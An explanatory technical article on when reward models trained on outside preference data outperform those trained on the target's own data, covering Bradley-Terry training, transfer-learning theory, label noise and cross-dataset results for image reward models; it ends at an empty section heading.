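# Why a preference model trained on outside data sometimes beats one trained on the target's own data

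## How a preference model is trained, and what makes it native or foreign

A preference model is a machine-learning model that learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs how to score the outputs of other models. The literature more often calls it a reward model, and this section calls it a judge for short. Developers of chatbots and image generators build judges because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer or a good picture, but most people can look at two and say which they like better. Once trained, a judge can score millions of outputs that no person will ever look at, and developers use the scores to select outputs or to train the model that produces them. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

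A preference model is trained on people's choices to predict what they would prefer. Its target is the set of prompts, outputs and people whose preferences it should predict. A native model is trained on choices collected from the target, while a foreign model is trained on choices from somewhere else. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) and *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) report cases where a model trained in another language beat one trained in the target's own, although one would expect a foreign model to do worse.

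When a preference model trained on outside data beats one trained on the target's own data, how surprising the result is depends on what made the losing model "native" and what the other model "won" at. Both words can mean several things, and the differences are easier to see once we know how a preference model is trained.

### Preference pairs

A preference model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two outputs, and a label recording which output was preferred. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, treat these elements as the minimum that all preference datasets share. The outputs may come from a language model or from people on a web forum, and the labels may come from hired contractors, volunteers or another AI system. Datasets range from about ten thousand pairs to several hundred thousand.

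*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual labeling process. The annotator reads a conversation, compares two candidate replies, and marks a point on a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Most developers then discard how strong the preference was and keep only which reply was preferred. Both replies may be wrong, in which case the label records only that one was less bad.

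Some projects ask for rankings instead. Labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), ranked four to nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but these overlap heavily, so the number of pairs can badly overstate how much independent information a dataset holds.

### From choices to scores

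To turn choices into scores, developers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. Each output gets a single number, its score r, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

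Suppose a user asks a cooking assistant how to rescue a stew that is too sour. Answer A suggests adding a spoonful of sugar and simmering for ten more minutes, and answer B suggests starting again. The judge gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 82 percent.

Training compares such predictions with the labels. The loss on one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

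loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the annotator picked A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the annotator picked B, it is −log 0.18, or about 1.70. Training repeatedly adjusts the judge's weights to reduce the average loss. Each pair pushes on the score difference with a strength equal to one minus the probability the judge gave to the actual label, which is 0.18 if the annotator chose A and 0.82 if B. A label that contradicts the judge therefore pushes about four and a half times as hard here as one that agrees with it. This helps when the judge is wrong, but it can also give extra weight to label noise, meaning labels that differ from what the annotator would choose on reflection, such as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button.

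The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it, so comparing the raw scores of two preference models is meaningless. If 70 out of 100 annotators pick response A, the loss is smallest when A's score is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap therefore reflects the share of annotators who picked A, not how strongly they preferred it.

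Giving each output a single score is a restrictive assumption. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that such scores cannot represent a cycle, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no three numbers can be ordered that way. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that, for improving a model's outputs, getting the order right matters more than the exact scores, and that an ordinary yes-or-no classifier can be trained to do this.

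The standard test of a judge, pairwise accuracy, also depends only on the order of the scores. It is the share of held-out preference pairs (pairs kept out of training) on which the judge gives the annotator's preferred output the higher score. A correct call with a gap of 0.01 between the scores counts as much as one with a gap of 5. Random guessing gets 50 percent, and 100 percent is out of reach because two people often label the same pair differently.

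### A small layer on a large model

Developers usually build a preference model from a pretrained language model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At each token, the network computes a long vector of numbers that represents the text so far. Its last layer turns this vector into a prediction of the next token. The developer replaces that layer with a scoring layer, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results to get the score.

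Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set this up with random starting weights in the new layer, on top of a model that they had already trained to write summaries. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) the scoring layer reads the vector at the token that ends the response, by which point the network has processed the whole answer. The recipe has barely changed since 2020, except in scale. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is a linear layer on a model with 72 billion parameters, and it went through its training pairs only once. Lambert gives a single pass as the common practice, to keep the judge from memorizing its examples. (There is a second family of judges, which write out a critique before giving a verdict, but most comparisons of native with foreign judges concern the scoring kind.)

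InstructGPT's preference model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts, which is tiny compared with the text used to pretrain its base model. So nearly everything a preference model can do with Korean grammar or the chemistry of a stew comes from pretraining. The preference pairs mostly determine which of the features already in the representation raise the score and which lower it. This is why a foreign preference model can work at all. Wu and colleagues expected a preference model trained in one language to work in others for this reason, provided that the base model had learned those languages. It also means that training on preference pairs can damage those pretrained abilities, since it usually changes the pretrained weights along with the new layer.

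One of the two main ways developers use a trained preference model is best-of-n selection. The language model generates n answers to the same prompt, the preference model scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The language model itself does not change.

In reinforcement learning from a judge, the language model writes answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score for diverging from the starting model, because the judge is least reliable on text unlike its training data.

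### Native in what?

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats every preference dataset as a domain with its own prompts, response styles, annotation protocol and accidental quirks. "The target's own data" covers all of these, but it helps here to consider three of them separately.

A dataset can share the target's prompts and outputs, its language, or its annotators. Lambert calls preference data "on-policy" when the outputs come from the model under training or its close relatives, and considers such data valuable because each model family has its own writing habits. A dataset shares the target's annotators when the people who made the choices are the people whose preferences the judge should predict, or at least resemble them.

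A hypothetical company in Seoul runs a cooking assistant that answers home cooks in Korean. The target consists of the cooks' questions, the assistant's draft answers, and the cooks' preferences between those answers. The company could train a preference model on any of the following.

| Dataset | Prompts and outputs | Language | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from an American recipe site, machine-translated into Korean | foreign | native | foreign |
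| The assistant's own questions and answers, translated into English and labeled by contractors in Ohio | native | foreign | foreign |
| English hotel reviews, compared by the assistant's own users | foreign | foreign | native |
| The assistant's own questions and answers in Korean, labeled by professional chefs | native | native | foreign |
| The assistant's own questions and answers in Korean, labeled by its users | native | native | native |

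The dataset labeled by chefs may be foreign even though most people at the company would call it "our own data", because chefs may reward technique where the users want dinner in twenty minutes. Foreign prompts or a foreign language cause an input shift, which changes the text the preference model has to read. Foreign annotators can cause a preference shift, which changes which answer counts as better even when the text is identical. Collecting more labels from the same annotators will not correct a preference shift.

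Real datasets also mix native and foreign parts. InstructGPT's prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, but about 40 contractors supplied the labels. The annotators are therefore foreign if the target is the customers, though the dataset is native in every sense if the target is the contractors.

The two cross-language papers also differ in how native their target-language data is. Hong and colleagues machine-translated about 86,000 English pairs, so their "native" judges are native in language only. For summarization, Wu and colleagues used human ratings of summaries in each of six languages, so their same-language judges learned from local texts rated by people who could read them. Beating Hong's native judges is therefore a much smaller achievement than beating Wu's summarization judges.

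### Beats at what?

"Beats" most often means higher pairwise accuracy on the target's held-out labels, probably because that accuracy is easy to measure and compare.

A developer will care more about whether the judge leads to better outputs. To test this, researchers use each judge to steer the same language model, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and have people compare the results. Wu and colleagues report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the steered model's answer beats the unsteered model's. A win rate of 50 percent means that steering with the judge did not improve the answers.

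The remaining meaning is closer agreement with what the target population values. To measure this, researchers need some record of those values besides the preference labels. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), for example, has the judge score each possible answer to opinion questions, then compares the resulting order with the opinions of different social groups.

A judge can be better in one of these senses and worse in another. Say the cooking company's native judge gets 75 percent of held-out pairs right and a foreign judge gets 72. One of the native judge's errors is to give a bonus to any answer that mentions sesame oil, because the better answers in its training pairs happened to mention it. The bonus rarely changes which answer in an ordinary pair scores higher, so it barely lowers accuracy. But if the assistant drafts 64 answers and keeps the one with the top score, the chosen recipes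 will include sesame oil even where it doesn't belong, such as in pancakes. If the foreign judge's errors are scattered at random, it may well select better recipes. A judge can also rank every pair correctly but with score gaps so small that, in reinforcement learning, the penalty for drifting from the starting model outweighs them and the model hardly improves.

A judge can also be as accurate as possible and still misrepresent what users value. Suppose 70 percent of users prefer shortcuts and 30 percent prefer the slow traditional method. A judge that scores the shortcut higher by 0.85 reproduces that split, while one that scores it higher by 5 implies that more than 99 percent of users want the shortcut. Both are 70 percent accurate on these pairs, the most any judge can reach if it gives an answer the same score for every user. If the chefs supplied the held-out labels, accuracy measures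 agreement with the chefs, whatever the users think.

### Candidate explanations

A foreign preference model might beat a native one for any of five reasons, and several may hold at once. The simplest is that a foreign dataset many times larger can make up for being somewhat off target. The foreign labels may also be cleaner, because the annotators had better instructions or more time. Hong and colleagues favor a third explanation, that training on the native pairs distorts the representations the pretrained model had learned more than training on the foreign pairs does. Wu and colleagues suspect that the foreign preference model has fewer exploitable errors, since a model writing in Korean will seldom produce the particular English words that an English-trained preference model overrates. Finally, the test itself may be flawed. If labelers reward something other than the quality that researchers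 meant to measure, a mismatch that Stiennon and colleagues note in earlier work, a foreign preference model can win on the test without being any better for the people it is supposed to represent.

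## What learning theory says about when borrowed data wins

Learning theory can quantify two of these explanations, the larger dataset and the cleaner labels. Statisticians studied the general problem, called domain adaptation or transfer learning, well before preference models became common. In this problem, there are many labeled examples from one place, the source, and few or none from the place that matters, the target. For a preference model trained on outside data, the source is wherever its preference pairs came from.

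Outside preferences may differ from the target's, and any difference adds an error that more outside data won't remove. The target's own data doesn't add this error, but a model trained on too few pairs, or on badly labeled ones, makes many mistakes. The model trained on outside data wins when the error from differing preferences is smaller than the error from having too few good labels.

### The domain adaptation bound

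The best-known result is a bound, meaning an upper limit, on the error of a rule trained in one domain and used in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for rules that sort inputs into two classes. Preference data fit this mold, with the annotator's choice as the class and the judge as the rule. A judge's error is then 100 percent minus its pairwise accuracy. If the samples are large enough for chance variation to drop out, the bound is

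target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

The source error is how often the preference model trained on outside data is wrong on new pairs from the same source. A developer can measure it by holding out some source pairs from training.

The quantity d measures input shift. Any two judges that the developer could have trained have a rate of disagreement on source pairs and a rate on target pairs. Half of d is the largest gap between those rates that any two such judges can produce. For example, if the source pairs are all about barbecue and the target pairs are all about kimchi, and two possible judges disagree on 2 percent of the barbecue pairs and 30 percent of the kimchi pairs, then half of d is at least 28 percentage points. Estimating d requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. The more easily the classifier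 separates them, the larger the estimated shift.

The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single judge can reach. This term captures preference shift. Suppose professional chefs and home cooks label the same pairs and disagree on 20 percent of them. There is no input shift, since the pairs are identical. On each pair where the groups disagree, any judge is wrong about one of them, so its two errors add up to at least 20 percentage points. A judge that predicts the chefs perfectly has a source error of zero and is wrong about the cooks 20 percent of the time.

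Unlabeled target data don't help in finding this out. Even if the company collected a million more questions and draft answers from its users, they would look just like the ones the chefs labeled, because only the labels differ. Ben-David and colleagues concede that estimating λ requires target labels, and that anyone with enough of them to estimate it accurately would not need the source data.

In their experiments, they treated λ as negligible. They trained classifiers on Amazon reviews of products such as books and DVDs, then tested them on telling positive from negative clothing reviews. Ignoring λ is reasonable there, since a buyer who calls something a waste of money dislikes it whether it is a novel or a coat. Sources that were easier to tell apart from clothing reviews gave higher errors, as one would expect from the bound. The same assumption is much riskier for preference data,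 where chefs and home cooks may want different answers.

A later version of the bound, made for preference models, has no λ. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, assume that one true scoring function holds in both domains, which rules out preference shift. Their bound therefore contains only the source error and a distance between the two sets of texts. Their method, DIAL, tries to reduce both by training a judge on labeled source pairs while adjusting the judge's representation until a second network can no longer distinguish source texts from target texts.

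DIAL improved on plain source training in most of Wu and Choudhury's tests, but in one test it left most of the gap between source and target training. The source was short fragments of student arguments (roughly 10 to 100 words), and the target was whole essays (200 to 600 words). The source-trained judge's scores correlated with human grades at 0.516. DIAL raised this to 0.577, while a judge trained on graded essays reached 0.857. Wu and Choudhury suspect that the two kinds of text are too different to align well. Graders of whole essays may also reward things that a fragment cannot have, such as an argument that builds from one paragraph to the next. If so, part of the gap comes from a difference in what counts as good, and aligning unlabeled texts would not close that part.

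### What a noisy label is worth

A preference model trained on the target's own data has no distribution shift, but its dataset is often small and its labels may be poor. For many learning methods, the error from limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so halving that error takes four times as many labels.

Now suppose every label has the same chance r of being flipped, whatever the pair. Take a kind of pair on which 60 of 100 people would choose answer A on reflection and 40 would choose B, a margin of 20. If 35 percent of the labels flip, the expected count becomes 53 to 47, a margin of 6. The margin has shrunk by a factor of 1 − 2r, here 0.3. Chance variation has not shrunk with it, and still moves the margin by about 10 either way in a sample of 100. Detecting a margin that is 0.3 times as large against the same background takes 1/0.3², or about 11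 times, as many labels. In general,

n labels with flip rate r are worth about n(1 − 2r)² clean ones

| Share of labels flipped | Clean labels that 1,000 such labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 640 |
| 20% | 360 |
| 30% | 160 |
| 35% | 90 |
| 40% | 40 |
| 50% | 0 |

Raising the flip rate from 20 to 35 percent removes three quarters of a dataset's remaining value, and the change can be hard to notice in annotator agreement. Two annotators who would always agree on reflection, but who each flip 20 percent of their labels independently, agree on 68 percent of pairs. At 35 percent, they still agree on about 55 percent.

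The factor 1 − 2r appears in the error guarantees that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived for classifiers in general. They altered the training loss so that, averaged over the random flips, it equals the loss on clean labels. When both classes have the same flip rate, the altered loss is

corrected loss = [(1 − r) × loss on the given label − r × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2r)

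The subtraction removes the flipped labels' average contribution, and the division restores the scale. But the division also magnifies chance variation, so the part of the error bound due to the limited sample grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2r). Offsetting this takes 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many labels.

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) obtained the same factor for preference pairs. They mainly studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate judge, but they also showed that the corrected loss works for training a judge. In a test on movie reviews with 40 percent of labels flipped, the corrected loss reversed most of the drop in reward that the flips had caused in a model trained with a judge.

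If fewer than 50 percent of the labels are randomly flipped, the judge needs more data to learn which answer most people prefer, but with enough data it will still learn this. The flips pull the judge's scores closer together, but the preferred answer still has more labels in its favor.

### How many native labels a foreign label is worth

A developer who has labels from both the source and the target will want to know how many source labels are worth one target label. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) derives this rate from the transfer exponent, ρ, which links a judge's excess error on the source to its excess error on the target. Excess error is how much worse a judge does than the best judge available. Ignoring constants, a judge with an excess error of e on the source can have an excess error of up to e^(1/ρ) on the target. An excess error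 of 1 percent on the source therefore allows up to 1 percent on the target when ρ = 1, and up to 10 percent when ρ = 2.

If the source and target data are equally noisy, n source labels are about as useful as n^(1/ρ) target labels. At ρ = 2, 100,000 source pairs are equivalent to about 316 target pairs, which a company could collect in an afternoon.

The exponent can also fall below 1, which makes a source label more useful than a target label. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer and describe two possible causes. The source labels may be less noisy, as when the source data comes from a controlled laboratory and the target data from the real world. Or the source may contain more examples near the decision boundary, a case that *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) also singles out. For a preference model, those examples are pairs of nearly equal answers, which locate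 the boundary between better and worse more precisely than a target dataset full of easy pairs. But human labels tend to be noisiest on close pairs, so it may be hard to get both advantages at once.

Transfer can also be easy in one direction and hard in the other, which a symmetric measure of distance such as d cannot show. Such a measure can also overstate how hard transfer is. Hanneke and Kpotufe give the example of learning a single cutoff, at 0.5, on a line. Target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and source inputs between 0 and 2. Half the source examples fall outside the target's range, so the learner needs about twice as many examples as it would from the target, but has no other disadvantage. Yet the divergence between the two domains is 1/4, as if the learner faced a permanent error of up to 25 percentage points.

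Their main results assume that the best judge for the source is also a best judge for the target, so they don't cover preference shift. In that setting, one can get within a constant factor of the best possible error by ignoring the less useful dataset, though nobody can tell in advance which dataset that is. This result partly justifies comparing judges trained only on the target's data with judges trained only on outside data, as most experiments on this question do.

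Hanneke and Kpotufe then drop the assumption and keep the foreign judge unless the native labels show it to be clearly worse than the native judge. The guarantee becomes the smaller of two quantities:

excess target error ≤ min{preference shift + error from limited foreign data, error from limited native data}

Preference shift here means the extra error that the best possible judge for the source makes on the target. It is separate from the error caused by having limited outside data, and it does not shrink as that data grows.

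Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, study two groups of people who label the same kind of inputs but with different probabilities. One of their examples is a large crowd of online workers and a few experts. An exponent γ relates how far each group's split is from 50-50. With γ = 0.3, the value in their simulations, a pair that splits the target group 52 to 48 splits the source group about 81 to 19, so each source label carries more information about which answer the majority prefers.

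Their formula for the worth of n source labels is

n^((2β + d) / (2γβ + d))

where β describes how smoothly the label probabilities vary from one input to the next and d is now the number of features that describe an input. Whenever γ is below 1, the exponent is above 1. In the simulations, which have two features, 2,000 source labels are worth about 120,000 target labels if one ignores constants. The advantage fades as features multiply. With 1,000 features the exponent is about 1.001, and a source label is worth roughly as much as a target label, apart from constants such as the noise discount. How many features matter to a pretrained model judging a recipe is anyone's guess. Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, extend the analysis to the case where the probabilities vary smoothly in both groups, and find that the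 best achievable error follows different formulas depending on which group's are smoother.

All of this requires both groups to favor the same answer on every pair. Cai and Wei's analysis applies if chefs are surer than home cooks that one stew recipe is better, but not if chefs prefer the other recipe. When it does apply, the model trained on outside data quickly learns which answer most users want. Even then, it overstates how much they agree, learning an 81 to 19 split where users are almost evenly divided.

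### An illustration of the crossover

The numbers in this example are invented to show how volume, noise and preference shift trade off. The cooking company has 5,000 native pairs, labeled in a hurry by its own users, with 35 percent of the labels flipped at random. It could instead use 100,000 foreign pairs with 20 percent flipped. After the noise discount, the native pairs are equivalent to 5,000 × 0.09 = 450 clean pairs and the foreign pairs to 100,000 × 0.36 = 36,000.

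Suppose a judge trained on n clean pairs falls short of the best possible judge by 3/√n because its data is limited. The native judge has 450 clean pairs, so its error is 3/√450, or about 14 points. The foreign judge has 36,000, so its error is 3/√36,000, or about 1.6 points, plus the preference shift, which is the share of pairs on which chefs and home cooks disagree. The foreign judge therefore wins if that shift is under about 12.5 points, or one pair in eight.

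The room shrinks as the company collects more native pairs of the same quality.

| Native pairs | Worth in clean pairs | Native error (points) | Foreign judge wins if the shift is below (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 450 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| 10,000 | 900 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| 23,000 | 2,070 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 40,000 | 3,600 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 100,000 | 9,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

With a shift of 5 points, the preference model trained on the target's own data needs about 23,000 raw pairs to match the one trained on outside data. When the two datasets are the same size, the model trained on outside data still does better if the shift is under 1.6 points, because its labels are cleaner.

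The company might do better to slow its annotators down than to hire more of them. Cutting the native flip rate from 35 to 20 percent would make the original 5,000 pairs as informative as 1,800 clean ones, the same gain it would get from 15,000 more pairs at the old quality. More foreign data would help little. A million foreign pairs would lower the foreign judge's error from 6.6 points to 5.5, and an infinite number would lower it to 5. Once the company has 40,000 native pairs, no amount of foreign data will put the foreign judge ahead.

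Ben-David and colleagues find a similar threshold in weighting source and target examples in a single training run. With values chosen to resemble their review data, the threshold is about 3,130 target examples. Their bound implies that with more target examples than this, the best weight for the source data is zero, however much of it there is. With fewer, a large source dataset should get some weight, but a very small one is still better ignored.

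### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The bounds are upper limits on error, so comparing them does not show which judge is better. A judge whose error is at most 60 percent may still be more accurate than one whose error is at most 40 percent. The limits can also be very loose. Suppose source and target are identical and 20 percent of labels are flipped in both. A perfect judge then disagrees with 20 percent of the labels, but the domain adaptation bound on its error is 60 percent. That is the sum of a source error of 20 points and a λ of 40, since even the best rule is wrong on 20 percent of labels in each domain. For two of the review sources, books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well over one half, which is more than the error rate of random guessing. Ben-David and colleagues therefore use the bound to predict the shape of the error curves and make no claim about its numerical value.

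The noise discount holds only if labels are flipped at random, and they seldom are. Misplaced clicks are random, but an annotator who picks the longer answer whenever both look plausible makes a systematic error, and more labels from the same person will only teach the preference model that error more thoroughly. Natarajan and colleagues allow different flip rates for the two classes, which for preference pairs would cover a habit of favoring whichever answer appears first, but they don't allow the chance of a flip to depend on what the answers contain.

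Systematic noise can therefore keep a foreign judge ahead for good. Say 8 percent of the company's native labels are wrong in a patterned way. The native judge will never get below about 8 points of error, while the foreign judge, with its 5-point shift, stays at 6.6. Whether anybody notices is another matter. If the held-out labels came from the same annotators, they contain the same habit, and the native judge will appear to be winning. (Random flips in the test labels have a milder effect and mainly make the gap between two judges look smaller.)

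The formula 3/√n also assumes that a judge learns from scratch. Theorists often derive such formulas by dividing the number of adjustable weights by the number of labels and taking the square root. A scoring layer that takes a vector of 4,096 numbers as input has about 4,096 weights, so with 5,000 labeled pairs this estimate gives an error of around 90 points, even without counting the billions of weights in the layers below. Real judges do far better because they have already learned most of what they need in pretraining.

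Pretraining should make a foreign judge more useful by reducing the effective input shift, but it also lets the native judge learn from fewer pairs. If the error in the illustration were 1/√n instead of 3/√n, the native judge would be off by 4.7 points and the foreign judge by 0.5 points plus the shift. The largest shift at which the foreign judge still wins would then drop from about 12.5 points to 4.2. The better the pretrained model, the less a difference in data volume can explain the foreign judge's win. None of these formulas describes the damage that training on preference pairs might do to a pretrained representation, which is the explanation that Hong and colleagues favor.

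### Recent theory for reward models

Newer work derives sample sizes for preference models directly, without borrowing them from classification. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study regret, which is the true quality a developer loses by always taking the judge's top-scoring output instead of the best one. Their theory includes a number α between 0 and 1 for how clear people's preferences are. Near 1, people favor the best output by a wide margin on almost every prompt. At 0, the theory makes no assumption about margins. With N preference pairs, regret falls roughly in proportion to

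N^(−β / [(d + 2β)(3 − 2α)])

where β is again a measure of smoothness, this time of the true scores, and d is the dimension of the input. In a toy case with d = 4 and β = 2, halving the regret takes about 16 times as many pairs when α is close to 1, and about 4,096 times as many when α is 0. Clear preferences help so much because a judge with imprecise scores still picks the right output when that output is far ahead of the rest.

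This favors cleaner labels over sheer volume as the explanation. However, Luo and colleagues consider a single population, and their α describes the preferences themselves as well as how carefully they were recorded. Better instructions can fix careless labels but not real disagreement among users.

How much extra preference data improves the outputs, as opposed to the judge's accuracy, is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They find that the gain in true reward from optimizing against a judge grows roughly as

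√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from and K is the divergence budget, a cap on how far optimization may move the model's outputs away from those of the starting model. When K is the smaller of the two, further comparisons bring no additional gain. The logarithm appears because they model optimization as picking the best of many outputs whose quality follows a bell curve. The best of 100 such outputs lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. Random label noise of the Bradley-Terry kind changes the constants and leaves the form of the law alone.

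To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a judge with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators. It labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, on which they trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. The experiment involved no preference shift, because the same large judge provided all the labels and measured success.

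If the law of Aouad and colleagues holds for human preferences too, more data improves reward much less than it improves accuracy. Under the 1/√n rule, going from 5,000 pairs to 100,000 cuts the error from limited data by a factor of about 4.5. Under their law, the same increase raises the attainable gain in reward by about 16 percent. An outside dataset twenty times larger could thus produce a much more accurate preference model but only slightly better recipes.

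## Published judges scored on one another's test sets

Researchers who release a new judge usually test it on their own dataset and on those of earlier judges. Their results tables are the easiest place to look for a judge trained on outside data that beats one trained on the target's own data, and the tables for image judges contain several examples.

### Three image judges

Three groups released judges for text-to-image generators in 2023. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of images people had made with the generator Stable Diffusion. Trained workers from a data annotation company ranked the images for each prompt, which gave about 137,000 pairs, including 6,399 for testing. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where people typed their own prompts and chose between two images.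 They trained their judge, PickScore, on about 584,000 of these choices. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contract workers to rank images and trained their judge, HPS v2, on about 645,000 pairs from those rankings.

On ImageReward's test set, HPS v2 scored 65.7 percent, ImageReward (the native judge) 65.1 and PickScore 62.9. Dataset size doesn't explain this order. PickScore was trained on more than four times as many choices as ImageReward but scored lower, while HPS v2 scored almost three points higher than PickScore with only a tenth more choices. When Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward on only 1,000 prompts (roughly 15,000 pairs), it scored 63.1 percent. PickScore's 584,000 foreign choices therefore produced about the same accuracy here as 15,000 native ones, although the two judges used different pretrained models.

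HPS v2's win is also too small to mean much by itself. If the 6,399 comparisons were independent, a score of 65 percent would have a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 6,399), or about 0.6 points, which is as large as the lead. But they come from only 466 prompts, with nearly 14 comparisons per prompt, all involving the same few images. If each prompt counted as a single observation, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the right figure lies somewhere in between. Repeating a measurement can also shift a score by more than HPS v2's lead. A later paper gives PickScore 61.6 percent on the same test set, 1.3 points less than Wu, Hao and colleagues found.

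HPS v2's training data isn't very different from ImageReward's, either. Contract workers labeled both. Most of HPS v2's prompts also came from DiffusionDB, though ChatGPT had rewritten them, and versions of Stable Diffusion made many of its images. ImageReward's training data, in turn, didn't perfectly match its own test set. Xu and colleagues built the test set from the labels of the annotators who agreed most with the researchers, and trained the judge on the other annotators' labels. If the two groups had somewhat different standards, ImageReward faced a small preference shift on its own test.

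Two annotators agreed with each other 65.3 percent of the time, about as often as either judge agreed with the test labels. Xu and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement on 40 other prompts, so it is only a rough guide to the test set. A judge can do better than a single person at this task because it learns from many people's choices, and their individual quirks partly cancel out.

### PickScore at home, and later image judges

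PickScore did much better on its own test set, where it scored 70.5 percent and human experts scored 68.0. Kirstain et al. call this superhuman, but the experts were the authors' friends and colleagues, who had to guess what a stranger had in mind when typing a prompt. In that sense they were outside judges too, while PickScore had learned from thousands of people using the same app. The test has only 500 examples, so its standard error is about 2 points. The scoring also gives half a point when only one of the judge and the user calls a tie, which raises the score for random guessing from 50 to 56.8 percent.

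In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) scored these judges and three others on several test sets. HPS, the predecessor of HPS v2, was trained on only 25,000 choices by users of the chat platform Discord. The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) was trained on 918,315 choices, which, according to *NoiseAR* (2025), cover aesthetics, match to the prompt, detail and overall quality. The third, HPSv3, is Ma and colleagues' own judge.

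| Judge | Training choices | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPS v2 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 25,000 | 61.2 | 66.7 | 77.6 |
| ImageReward | about 130,000 | 65.1 (native) | 61.1 | 74.0 |
| PickScore | 584,000 | 61.6 | 70.5 (native) | 79.8 |
| HPS v2 | 645,000 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 (native) |
| MPS | 918,000 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 83.5 |
| HPSv3 | 1.5 million | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 (partly native) |

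MPS is the strongest case of a model trained on outside data beating one trained on the target's own data. It beat ImageReward on ImageReward's test set by 2.4 points, which is four times the smaller standard error and slightly more than the larger one. Its 0.2-point lead over HPS v2 on HPS v2's test set is too small to show a difference.

HPSv3 outscores the native judge on every test set, but it is harder to classify as native or outside. Its dataset extends that of HPS v2, so it is partly native to the HPS v2 test set. Ma and colleagues trained it on 1.5 million pairs, but their new dataset has 1.17 million, so some pairs probably came from elsewhere, possibly including the older datasets. On Pick-a-Pic, it leads PickScore by 2.3 points, about one standard error.

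Among judges trained on outside data, more training data mostly goes with higher accuracy on ImageReward's test, but not on Pick-a-Pic's. There, HPS scored 66.7 percent after training on 25,000 choices, while HPS v2 scored 63.8 percent after training on about 26 times as many. HPS and PickScore learned from people who were making images for themselves, whereas contract workers labeled the data for HPS v2. This fits the idea that whose preferences a judge learns can matter more than how many it learns from. It is weak evidence, though, because the gap is about one and a half standard errors, and the scores are comparable only if Ma and colleagues gave half points for ties, as Kirstain and colleagues did.

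Native judges often beat outside judges by a clear margin. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) tested judges on a later version of Pick-a-Pic and a second set called Pick-High. PickScore averaged 79.0 percent, against 72.9 for HPS v2 and 63.8 for ImageReward. A native judge can fall behind as the target changes. *HPSv3++* (2026) argues that HPSv3 learned mostly from images made by older generators and ranks images from newer ones poorly.

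HPSv3++ is a newer judge whose training added 212,000 labeled pairs of images from a recent generator, Qwen-Image. It scored 86.7 percent on HPSv3's test set, where HPSv3 scored 76.9. The gain can't be credited to outside data alone, because HPSv3++ also trained on HPSv3's own data and used a newer pretrained model. Accuracy was only about 77.5 percent after the stage that added the new pairs. Most of the gain must have come later, when the training procedure changed and the judge began to take into account how capable the generator was.

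The new pairs are also a questionable test set, because the developers removed pairs when HPSv3 and a second AI judge both disagreed with the human label. This filter cut about 309,000 human judgments to 212,000, so the remaining test pairs leave out many of the cases where an AI judge and a person disagree.

### Judges trained on forum votes

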